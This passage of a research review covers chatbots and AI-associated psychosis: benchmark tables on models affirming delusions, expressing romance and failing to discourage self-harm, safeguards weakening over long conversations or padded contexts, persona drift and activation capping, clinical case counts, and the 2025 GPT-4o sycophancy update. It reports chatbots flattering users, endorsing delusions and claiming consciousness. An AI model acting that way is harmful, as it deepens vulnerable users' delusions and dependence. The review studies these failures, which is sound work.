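GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm in the main test (0.7% of replies for violence, none for self-harm), so a change would be hard to detect. It became more affectionate and more willing to join in the user's delusion, but not measurably more sycophantic. The sycophancy result is more surprising, because sycophancy is the usual explanation for what goes wrong in long conversations.

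The researchers conclude that conversation length has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's earlier replies. The control does not quite establish this, because p measures the share of earlier replies that were delusional, not their number. Ten earlier replies, half of them delusional, give the model five examples to copy, while sixty at the same share give it thirty. The equation treats the two histories as equal, so the effect it attributes to length may come from the larger number of examples. It also has no term for what the user wrote.

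### Differences between the models

The paper reports the length tests for GPT-5.4 only. For the other models it gives results on the stretches of up to 20 messages, and these vary enormously:

| Model | Endorses the delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm | Discourages violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% | 20.1% |
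| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% | 19.1% |

Almost all models still handle violence poorly. Newer and larger models often did better, but not reliably. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo (50.3% against 32.3%), and Claude Opus 4.7 showed about twice as much relationship behavior as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no clear difference. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose reasoning is readable, often justified playing along by classifying the conversation as role-play or creative writing.

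Every model did better than the original transcripts on all four harmful groups of behavior, but much of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the stretches of conversation. They selected moments when the chatbot had behaved badly, and because replies vary by chance, a second attempt tends to be closer to the model's average. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same messages, delusional content fell from 86.2% to 50.3%.

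Moore and colleagues expected this effect, and add that the original chatbots may also have used system prompts, memories of other chats and different versions of GPT-4o. A fair measure of progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 therefore starts from the rerun. Delusional content fell from 50.3% in the rerun to 15.6% with GPT-5.4, a large drop but only half the drop from the transcripts.

### When a longer history makes a model safer

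*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same long conversation and found that some became less safe as it grew while others became safer. One of the researchers had created the conversation in ChatGPT by playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of the 116 turns, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming to be conscious and helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

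The team then sent each model 12 test messages with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. In one message, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication. Raters who did not know which model they were reading scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and from 0 to 3 for safety.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the conversation history grew, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. It denied being conscious when asked with no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" when given the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 for risk with no history, so its safeguards were weak from the start.

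Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer with the conversation history. GPT-5.2 quoted Lee's earlier statements back to him as causes for concern. Claude, which received Anima's replies as if they were its own, repeatedly broke off, apologized for having reinforced the delusion and urged him to call someone. Its safety score rose from 1.96 with no history to 2.79 with half of it, then fell to 2.47 with all of it.

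A conversation's history gives a model both text to continue and evidence about the user. GPT-4o mostly continued the text. Replies from the two safer models reflected the evidence, and more evidence made their interventions firmer.

This seems to conflict with DelusionEval, where GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5.2, discouraged harm less as the history grew. But the comparisons start from different points. Nicholls and colleagues start with an empty context, which gives no way to tell a deluded user from one toying with an idea. DelusionEval starts with up to 20 messages, often enough to show that something is wrong, and then adds hundreds. Perhaps the first messages help a good model respond to the danger, and many more messages weaken that response. Claude's peak at the middle length would fit this explanation, though the later dip was modest. Neither team followed one model from an empty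 context to hundreds of messages, and Nicholls and colleagues used a single invented conversation with one reply per condition, so the explanation remains a guess.

### Warning signs that never add up

Testing whether a model connects warning signs requires a conversation in which danger builds slowly. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages, one for each day of a month, in the voice of a stressed, isolated and sleepless man. His mild odd experiences turn into psychotic ideas, and he asks increasingly suspicious questions about technology. In late 2025 the researchers sent the same messages to 15 models.

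Four psychology students rated every reply on a scale from 1, for naive engagement with the man's ideas, to 4, for a settled view of them as a mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model advised him to limit or stop his conversations with chatbots:

| Model | First treats the messages as a possible mental health problem | Days with advice to step back from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
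| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Four of the 15 models never moved beyond naive engagement. As the man got worse, their replies discussed his theories less and offered more comfort, but did not suggest that the theories might be symptoms. A relative who read any one of those replies would probably have found it kind.

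Recognizing that the man was unwell did not guarantee that a model would protect him either. GPT-5.1 Instant had come to see his condition in clinical terms by day 21, but it kept offering itself as his helper and never suggested that he take a break from it. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, even though his condition was deteriorating. This is close to the pattern OpenAI described, in which a model refers the user to help early in a conversation but stops doing so later.

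An early alarm also has drawbacks. On day 3 the man had reported little beyond what a healthy person might say after a bad week, and Sterna and colleagues call Haiku 4.5's response "premature medicalization". A chatbot that sends everyone with an odd experience to a psychiatrist will drive away many people who are well, and perhaps some who are not. The study used one script and one conversation per model, so the exact days matter less than the spread between models. It also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because the messages get more alarming as the conversation grows.

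### Length or content

Researchers have proposed four causes inside the model for the weakening of safeguards: it drifts away from its default assistant character, it imitates its own earlier replies, its instructions lose influence, and it was trained mostly on short exchanges. Drift has direct experimental support, though only in open models much less capable than the leading ones. Imitation is well established in general, but how much it contributes to weakening safeguards is unknown. The other two are mostly conjecture as explanations for this weakening.

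All four explanations have to fit the evidence on whether length alone can weaken safeguards. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave the agents harmful tasks and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of meaningless or unrelated text, which added length without any relationship, flattery or delusion. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the main text. GPT-5 continued to refuse most of the tasks.

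Length can therefore change how often a model refuses, even without any persuasive content, but not in a consistent direction. Some of the apparent change in safety may be a general decline in performance. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that all of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals came from its safety training.

The content of a conversation can matter far more than its length. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, which produced an average of 90 messages from each student and about 34,000 tokens of conversation. The researchers then asked five models to judge ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic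 if it did not even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a short profile of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

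In the first three models, a brief profile like one a memory feature might store had a much larger effect than the two weeks of conversation it summarized. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the difference. A fifth model, Llama 4 Scout, became 25 points more sycophantic with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile. It also became 15 points more sycophantic after reading machine-written conversations that held no information about the student.

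Jain and colleagues measured flattery in everyday advice, and the students they studied were not in crisis. Still, the result suggests that starting a new chat may not make a model candid again if the memory feature carries a profile of the user into it.

### Imitation of earlier replies

Language models pick up patterns from the text in their context, an ability called in-context learning. For example, a user can show a model three examples of a format and get a fourth in the same style. Nicholls and colleagues explain that the more relevant material the context contains, the more weight the model gives it, sometimes enough to override what the model learned in training. A conversation history full of replies that affirm a delusion works like a long list of examples.

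In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in ordinary tasks. Average performance on six kinds of task was 39% lower when models received the details over several messages instead of all at once, and models that went wrong did not recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to misunderstandings about what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability.

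For delusions, the closest measurement comes from Mehta and colleagues, who analyzed chat logs and found that a chatbot's own delusional messages had the most lasting influence on what it wrote next. The experiment with Lee shows that a conversation's history can cause the change, since nothing else differed between conditions. But that history contained Lee's messages as well as Anima's, so GPT-4o may have been adapting to the user more than copying the chatbot. Researchers could separate the two by keeping Lee's messages and replacing Anima's replies with sober ones. If GPT-4o then stayed safe, imitation would be the main cause.

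### Fading instructions and short training conversations

When a model writes a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier part of the context influences the result. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens is half of a 2,000-token context but only 1% of a 100,000-token one. As the conversation grows, attention is divided between the same fixed instructions and more and more other text, although it is not simply proportional to length.

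In a 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model, a character in its system prompt and had it converse with a copy of itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the model had drifted significantly from the character within eight rounds. Li and colleagues called this effect attention decay. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that padding did more harm between the instructions and the point where the agent began work than before the instructions.

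However, weakening adherence to the system prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Nicholls and colleagues used no system prompt of their own, and GPT-4o's safeguards, which came from training, still failed. Weakening adherence might make the problem worse in a product that relies on the system prompt for safety rules.

The training itself may cover too few long conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, notes that developers normally collect preferences only on the last message of a conversation. *MUSIC* (2025) identifies the same limitation in standard datasets, which compare final replies and so teach a model little about the quality of a whole conversation. Conversations in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chats, average 2.5 turns, according to Jain and colleagues. A model that learned its safety rules from exchanges like these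 would have little training relevant to the two-hundredth turn.

Evidence on whether longer training conversations would help is mixed, and it concerns ability more than safety. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a task spread over several messages as they would answer the same task in one. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so at least that gap is not a fixed limit of the technology. But *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes an experiment on using software tools in which training only on multi-turn examples made a model worse at multi-turn tasks. To test the effect on safeguards directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same safety rules, one with short conversations and one with long ones, and compare them after 300 messages.

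### Drift away from the assistant

The most detailed account of a mechanism comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor and jester to oracle, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers that pass through a model's layers as it writes. They averaged these for each role and for the model's normal manner, and then calculated

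Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations across the other roles)

A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character. Roles such as consultant and evaluator are near the assistant end, while ghost, bard and prophet are far from it.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing tasks. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's nature, whichever model played the user. Qwen 3 32B at first gave hedged answers to a simulated user who believed the model was conscious. Later, when the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Llama 3.3 70B also drifted with a lonely user and endorsed their wish to leave the world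 behind, missing an obvious sign of crisis.

Drift could be only a symptom that accompanies bad replies, so Lu and colleagues intervened on it. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h whenever the position along the axis v falls below a minimum τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the reply's current position. In an example where τ is 5 and v has length 1, a position of 7 makes the minimum 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5.

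Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful role, without lowering performance on four standard tests. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the cap in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion and Llama responded to the signs of distress. The user's messages were identical, so the model's position on the axis must have contributed to the original failures. However, the 60% reduction was measured on prompts designed to elicit harm, and the evidence from longer conversations is limited to a few case studies.

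Drift was also less gradual than the word suggests, because the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about what it is like to be an AI moved them away. In these models, a conversation's length seems to matter less than its topic. The two are hard to separate in a real conversation, because someone who has spent an evening asking a chatbot what it is like to be an AI will probably bring it up again in the next message.

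None of the three models was near the frontier when the study appeared, and 15 turns is short compared with the conversations of 2025. GPT-5.4's behavior in DelusionEval would fit the same explanation, since longer histories raised its displays of affection more than anything else. Confirming that would require access to the model's activations, which only OpenAI has.

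## How many people are affected and whether the chatbot is the cause

A replay test can show that a model gives a deluded user bad answers, but not how many such users there are or whether the answers made their condition worse. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress, and psychiatrists in the United States and Denmark have searched patient records for people whom chatbots may have harmed.

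### OpenAI's weekly estimates

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure that Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. Applying OpenAI's percentages to it gives these numbers:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
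| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added to get a total, because some users show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

These estimates are counts of people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal plans and gets good help is counted the same way as someone it encourages. The estimates may also leave out people who were harmed. OpenAI treats isolated delusions as less severe than psychosis or mania, so the 0.07% might not include a user like Allan Brooks, who at first believed only that he had found an important formula.

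To estimate how many of these distressed people ChatGPT harmed, one would need to know how often it answered them badly and how often a bad answer changed what they believed or did. OpenAI reported that bad answers had become less frequent in real conversations, but did not say how frequent they were before or after.

A weekly figure is also not enough to estimate how many people are affected in a year. If every psychotic or manic episode lasted four weeks and nobody had more than one, 560,000 people a week would mean about 7.3 million a year. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly total would still be 560,000.

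Rare signs are hard to count even within one week. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would flag about 100 of them for each person who is ill. OpenAI's detection system must make far fewer false alarms than that, since it flagged so few users in total, but very small error rates still matter. Here are three invented detectors, each applied to 100,000 users:

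| Users who really show the signs | Correctly flagged | Flagged by mistake | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (80% of them) | 62 (0.062% of the rest) | 70 |
| 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (0.03%) | 70 |
| 130 | 65 (50%) | 5 (0.005%) | 70 |

All three detectors flag 0.07% of users. Among 800 million people, the true number showing signs would be 80,000 in the first case and just over a million in the last. The first detector is right about more than 99.9% of the users who show no signs, but nearly nine in ten of the people it flags show none. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives, but did not publish its error rates or say whether it had corrected its estimates for them.

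### Patients at Vanderbilt and in Denmark

Patient records avoid some of these problems, because a clinician has met the person. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians noticed a rise in patients with delusions related to AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues then searched the records of everyone who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of 215,712 patients, or about one in 7,700.

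*与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (刘, 2026) reports that a search found 73 patients with a diagnosis of psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Reviewers judged that chatbot use had worsened the symptoms of 28. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it. For the remaining 17, chatbot use had no clear effect either way.

The reviewers sorted the 28 patients with worsened symptoms by the role the chatbot had played. Their categories match those that John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, explains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026):

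| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms the person already has | 18 (64%) |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 (21%) |
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in someone who had none | 3 (11%) |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over time | 0 |

One patient fitted none of the roles. No case fell into the co-author category, which is odd because Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT look like co-authorship. Such cases may rarely reach a hospital. Or clinicians may seldom read the thousands of messages they would need to tell whether a chatbot had helped write the story or only agreed with it.

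Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Only ten of the 28 were outside the amplifier category, so at least seven of the first-episode patients had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse. The higher percentage does not show that chatbots started most of these episodes. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Age may also explain the difference, since first episodes tend to come early in life and younger people may use chatbots more.

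The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 patients came for treatment after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. The study covers about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. At a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in the later period, so its greater length doesn't fully explain the 24. But if average chatbot use was four times as high in the later period and each user's risk stayed the same, the expected number would also be about 24. That much growth is quite possible, because the study period began the day after ChatGPT's launch.

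Clinicians also had more reason to ask about chatbots and record the answers after the press covered AI delusions. GPT-4o may still have been more dangerous than other models. To find out, researchers would need to know which model each patient used and whether new cases became rarer after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026. The Vanderbilt records end two months after the withdrawal.

The Danish study came from a group led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who had warned about chatbots and delusions in 2023. The researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 people. In 38 of these patients, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful effects, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts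 or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The Danish records stop on June 12, 2025, before most of the press coverage, so publicity is a weaker explanation for these cases than for Vanderbilt's. Still, Østergaard attributes some of the increase in such notes to growing awareness among staff. He also thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", because nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots.

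If only delusions are counted, the Danish rate is about 0.02% of patients, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Neither is an estimate of how often chatbots worsen psychosis. The numerators include only cases that a clinician wrote down, and the denominators include patients who never used a chatbot or whose conditions are unrelated to psychosis.

When Torous began to read about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. This is compatible with Vanderbilt's 28 patients in 40 months, which is fewer than one a month at a large medical center. A psychiatrist elsewhere could easily go a year without recognizing a case. A harm that rare in any one clinic could still affect many people worldwide when a product has 800 million users.

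### Four causal claims

A chatbot might start a delusion, worsen one, delay help, or merely feature in a delusion that would have taken the same course without it. The evidence needed to establish each claim is different:

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot starts the delusion | People with no symptoms become ill more often if they use chatbots heavily, or use a more sycophantic one, than otherwise similar people |
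| It worsens the delusion | Patients improve more when researchers randomly assign them to stop using chatbots |
| It delays help | People with symptoms who confide in a chatbot reach a doctor later than similar people who do not |
| It merely features in the delusion | The delusion begins before the person uses a chatbot, or continues unchanged without one |

The evidence that chatbots can start a delusion so far consists mainly of individual cases, including Vanderbilt's three catalysts. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic for the first time while using a chatbot. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) adds that the woman had hoped the chatbot could digitally resurrect her dead brother, and that it told her, "You're not crazy." She had also been sleeping badly, which can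 contribute to psychosis by itself.

The case of a 13-year-old girl in London has better evidence of timing but even more competing explanations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents found thousands of messages between her and the chatbot, beginning three months before she arrived at the hospital with delusions of grandeur. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a family history of mood disorder, a likely viral infection and total insomnia, and she regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. The chatbot may have supplied the content of her delusions, contributed to her sleeplessness (she recalled talking to it for five hours at night), or both. The messages cannot show whether she would have become ill that month without the chatbot.

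Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* explains that psychosis often begins when a trigger such as a breakup, a bereavement or a strong drug affects someone who is already vulnerable. A chatbot could be a trigger without being the only cause, which is partly why it is hard to say whether chatbots "start" psychosis. Torous considers it very rare for a chatbot to set off psychosis, and Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, thinks it unlikely in someone with no underlying vulnerability.

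**Worsening a delusion.** The claim that chatbots do this has the most support. Clinicians saw it in 18 Vanderbilt patients, the Danish notes describe similar cases, and chatbots affirm delusions in many of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed. None of this evidence shows how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. A comparison would be possible, because asking patients to stop using a chatbot raises fewer ethical problems than asking healthy people to start. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) recommends exploring plans with patients to restrict their access during acute illness. A clinic could introduce such plans for half of its willing patients first and compare the two groups' recovery.

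**Delaying help.** In that same case, the treating team thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected how the patient engaged with treatment, but did not consider it the primary cause of the psychosis. The chatbot had given advice that conflicted with theirs. A few cases like this show that a delay can happen, but not how often. Chatbots may also speed help up, since a person who would never have told a relative about hearing voices might tell ChatGPT and take its advice to see a doctor. That person's medical record might not mention a chatbot, while the record of a patient who refuses medication because of one probably would.

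**Merely featuring in a delusion.** Vanderbilt's 28 patients with delusions about AI but no record of using it are good evidence that AI can feature in a delusion without causing it, although some may have used a chatbot without telling anyone. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who comes to believe a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. Several of these claims can also be true of one person at different times, for example if a chatbot first appears in a delusion and then confirms it for weeks.

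### The sceptical case

With so many users, some people would become psychotic while using ChatGPT even if it were harmless. Michigan Medicine cites survey data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice. At that rate, if 1,000 people of that age had a first episode and AI played no part, about 220 of them would still have been using it for such advice. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts the share of people who use chatbots for mental health higher, at roughly 25% to 50%, though some of those estimates cover only people who already use chatbots. A few hundred alarming stories could therefore accumulate even if chatbots caused none of the cases.

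Mental illness may also cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of mania, and heavy chatbot use could be another.

A July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25 fits this explanation. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports their answers to questions about AI use and about experiences that can precede psychosis. Among AI users whose answers indicated an elevated risk of psychosis, 22% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend or therapist. For each statement about delusion-like experiences involving AI, between 13% and 31% of this group agreed.

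Yet people who had never used AI had almost the same average risk score as those who had (13.1 and 13.9). If chatbots commonly pushed young people toward psychosis, the gap would probably be larger. But a rare, severe effect would hardly change the average. The survey also collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether heavy use or the symptoms came first.

The best-known cases are also a selected group. Torous points out that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts. He adds that people in these stories often stayed up all night and withdrew from others, which can trigger psychosis in someone with a genetic predisposition.

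That last point offers developers limited reassurance, because a chatbot that keeps someone awake until dawn could contribute to an episode through lost sleep, even if all its answers are accurate. Better answers would not prevent that, but a reminder to take a break might.

### What transcripts, timing and experiments add

Coincidence can explain why a person who became ill had been using a chatbot, but not what the chatbot wrote. ChatGPT repeatedly assured Brooks that his discovery was real, whereas the shower in Sarma's comparison does not give the patient new reasons to believe a delusion.

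The order in which ideas appear in a chat log can help separate the explanations. If delusional ideas appear in the user's messages first and the chatbot only repeats them, reverse causation is more likely. If the chatbot introduces an idea that the user later adopts, it must have contributed at least to the content of the delusion. Mehta and colleagues found that users and chatbots influenced each other in the logs they studied. But a log may start after the first signs of psychosis, which can precede a diagnosis by months, and a person may not mention them to a chatbot until they are severe.

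Experiments can test chatbots' responses without involving patients. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* gave ChatGPT messages with and without psychotic content, and clinicians rated the replies blind. All three versions tested often responded inappropriately, or only partly appropriately, to the psychotic messages, according to JAMA Network's release on the study. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use. Together with the tests on longer conversations, these results show that chatbots can affirm delusions regardless of who the user is.

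It has not been proved that the affirmation makes a real patient's delusion stronger or longer-lasting. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or exacerbate psychosis. That is fair as a standard of proof, but the claim that they cause it is more uncertain than the claim that they worsen it. A chatbot has caused a psychosis only if the person would have stayed well without it, at least for a time, and there is hardly any direct evidence on that. To worsen one, it only needs to make an existing belief firmer through weeks of agreement. The logs, the clinical cases and the experiments all suggest that this happens, and it would be surprising if no vulnerable person were affected.

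Sarma's group at the University of California, San Francisco, is collecting more direct evidence by inviting psychiatric patients to share their chatbot logs, which it will compare with what clinicians know about the patients' mental health. If both the messages and the symptoms are dated, the researchers could check which came first without relying on anyone's memory.

### Causation in dependence and suicide

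People can become attached to a chatbot only by using one, so the dispute over emotional reliance is about whether the attachment makes their lives worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covered 119 articles, found that problematic use, marked by dependency and withdrawal, is associated with mental health symptoms. This could be because unhappy people turn to chatbots, because chatbots make people unhappy, or both. The randomized trials are better evidence of causation, and they found small average effects on loneliness and social satisfaction. However, they provide little evidence about the 1.2 million weekly users in whom OpenAI detected heightened attachment, since few of those people would have resembled a typical trial volunteer.

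The same four possibilities apply to suicide as to delusions, and the Raine lawsuit shows why it is important to separate them. OpenAI has responded that Adam showed serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. If this is true, it is a strong argument that the chatbot did not start his suicidal thoughts. It is a much weaker answer to the allegations that ChatGPT isolated him and helped him plan his death, because someone already at risk may be more easily harmed in those ways.

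Where safeguards weakened during a conversation, researchers can replay it with and without the earlier turns to test whether the history made the model's reply dangerous. They cannot determine from this whether the person who received that reply would have lived if the model had given the safe one.

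## Why pre-release tests missed these failures

A single-turn test estimates how often a model answers badly when a message has no conversation before it. With enough well-chosen messages, the estimate can be very accurate. It covers any fault that appears in a first reply, such as giving dangerous instructions, failing to notice that a user is in crisis or praising a hopeless business plan. However, adding more messages makes the estimate more precise only for first replies. How well it predicts the 400th reply in a conversation depends on how the model fails.

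### Three kinds of failure

**A constant error rate.** Suppose a chatbot gets one conversion from miles to kilometers wrong in every 1,000, and is no more likely to slip late in a conversation than early. If the errors are independent, a user who asks for *n* conversions gets at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Conversions | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
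| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A larger single-turn test would catch this fault. If a chatbot makes an error in one of every 1,000 replies, a tester who sends 100 messages has a 90% chance of seeing no errors and may report a perfect score. With 3,000 messages, the chance of seeing at least one error is 95%, and with 10,000 the tester can expect about ten, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The tester can then use the length of people's conversations to estimate how many users will see an error. If errors were independent, 63% of users would see at least one over 1,000 replies. In practice errors tend to cluster, so fewer users would see any, but some of them would see several.

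Some errors appear only after a long context. For example, a chatbot asked at the start of a chat to give recipes in metric units may comply for 200 messages, then drift back to cups and ounces. A tester who puts the request and a recipe question into one message will get grams every time, however often they repeat the test. To find the error, the tester has to put a long conversation before the question. DelusionEval did this by adding 350 earlier messages to conversations about suicide, and GPT-5.4 then more often failed to discourage self-harm.

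Replies that are each acceptable can add up to harm. If someone packing for a trip asks a chatbot whether to take a second sweater, then an umbrella, then hiking boots, it can sensibly say yes each time, but after forty answers the suitcase is over the airline's weight limit. A single-turn test would miss this problem, however large the test, and so would a multi-turn test whose judge grades each reply separately. The judge has to assess the replies together. Emotional reliance can develop in the same way, through a kind message every evening while the user's friendships lapse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar problem on the user's side, where a message that seems harmless on its own is part of a worrying pattern within a conversation or across several.

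The 2025 conversations often combined these failures. When ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that his formula was a real discovery, the answer was wrong regardless of what came before it, so a single-turn test might have exposed the same fault. But weeks of praise probably made that answer more likely, and more than fifty such reassurances did more damage than one could have.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give an idea of how much a test can miss by stopping at the first reply. They had a second model play users who wanted undeserved agreement or praise, and ran 390 such scenarios on each of eight recent models. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies. When a model failed, the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly, and the researchers noted which reply contained it:

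| Reply | Share of sycophancy failures |
|---|---|
| First | 6% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 20% |
| Fourth | 26% |
| Fifth | 31% |

Under their ordinary system prompt, the models failed in about 47% of conversations. If the researchers had counted only the failures quoted from first replies, the figure would have been about 3%. If the error rate had been the same in every reply, each reply would have contained about a fifth of the failures.

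That gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the simulated users were supposed to apply more pressure as they went on, which made later messages harder to answer well. A failure may also have begun before the sentence the judge quoted. The result depends on the type of failure. Only 2% of capitulations to pressure appeared in the first reply, compared with about a third of failures to acknowledge a user's feelings. Single-turn tests are therefore a reasonable way to look for coldness, but they would miss most capitulation.

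### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. The update flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. On May 2, OpenAI published an unusually detailed review of how it had missed the problem.

OpenAI described four kinds of checks before a release, and they gave different signals about this update:

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
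|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tests for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
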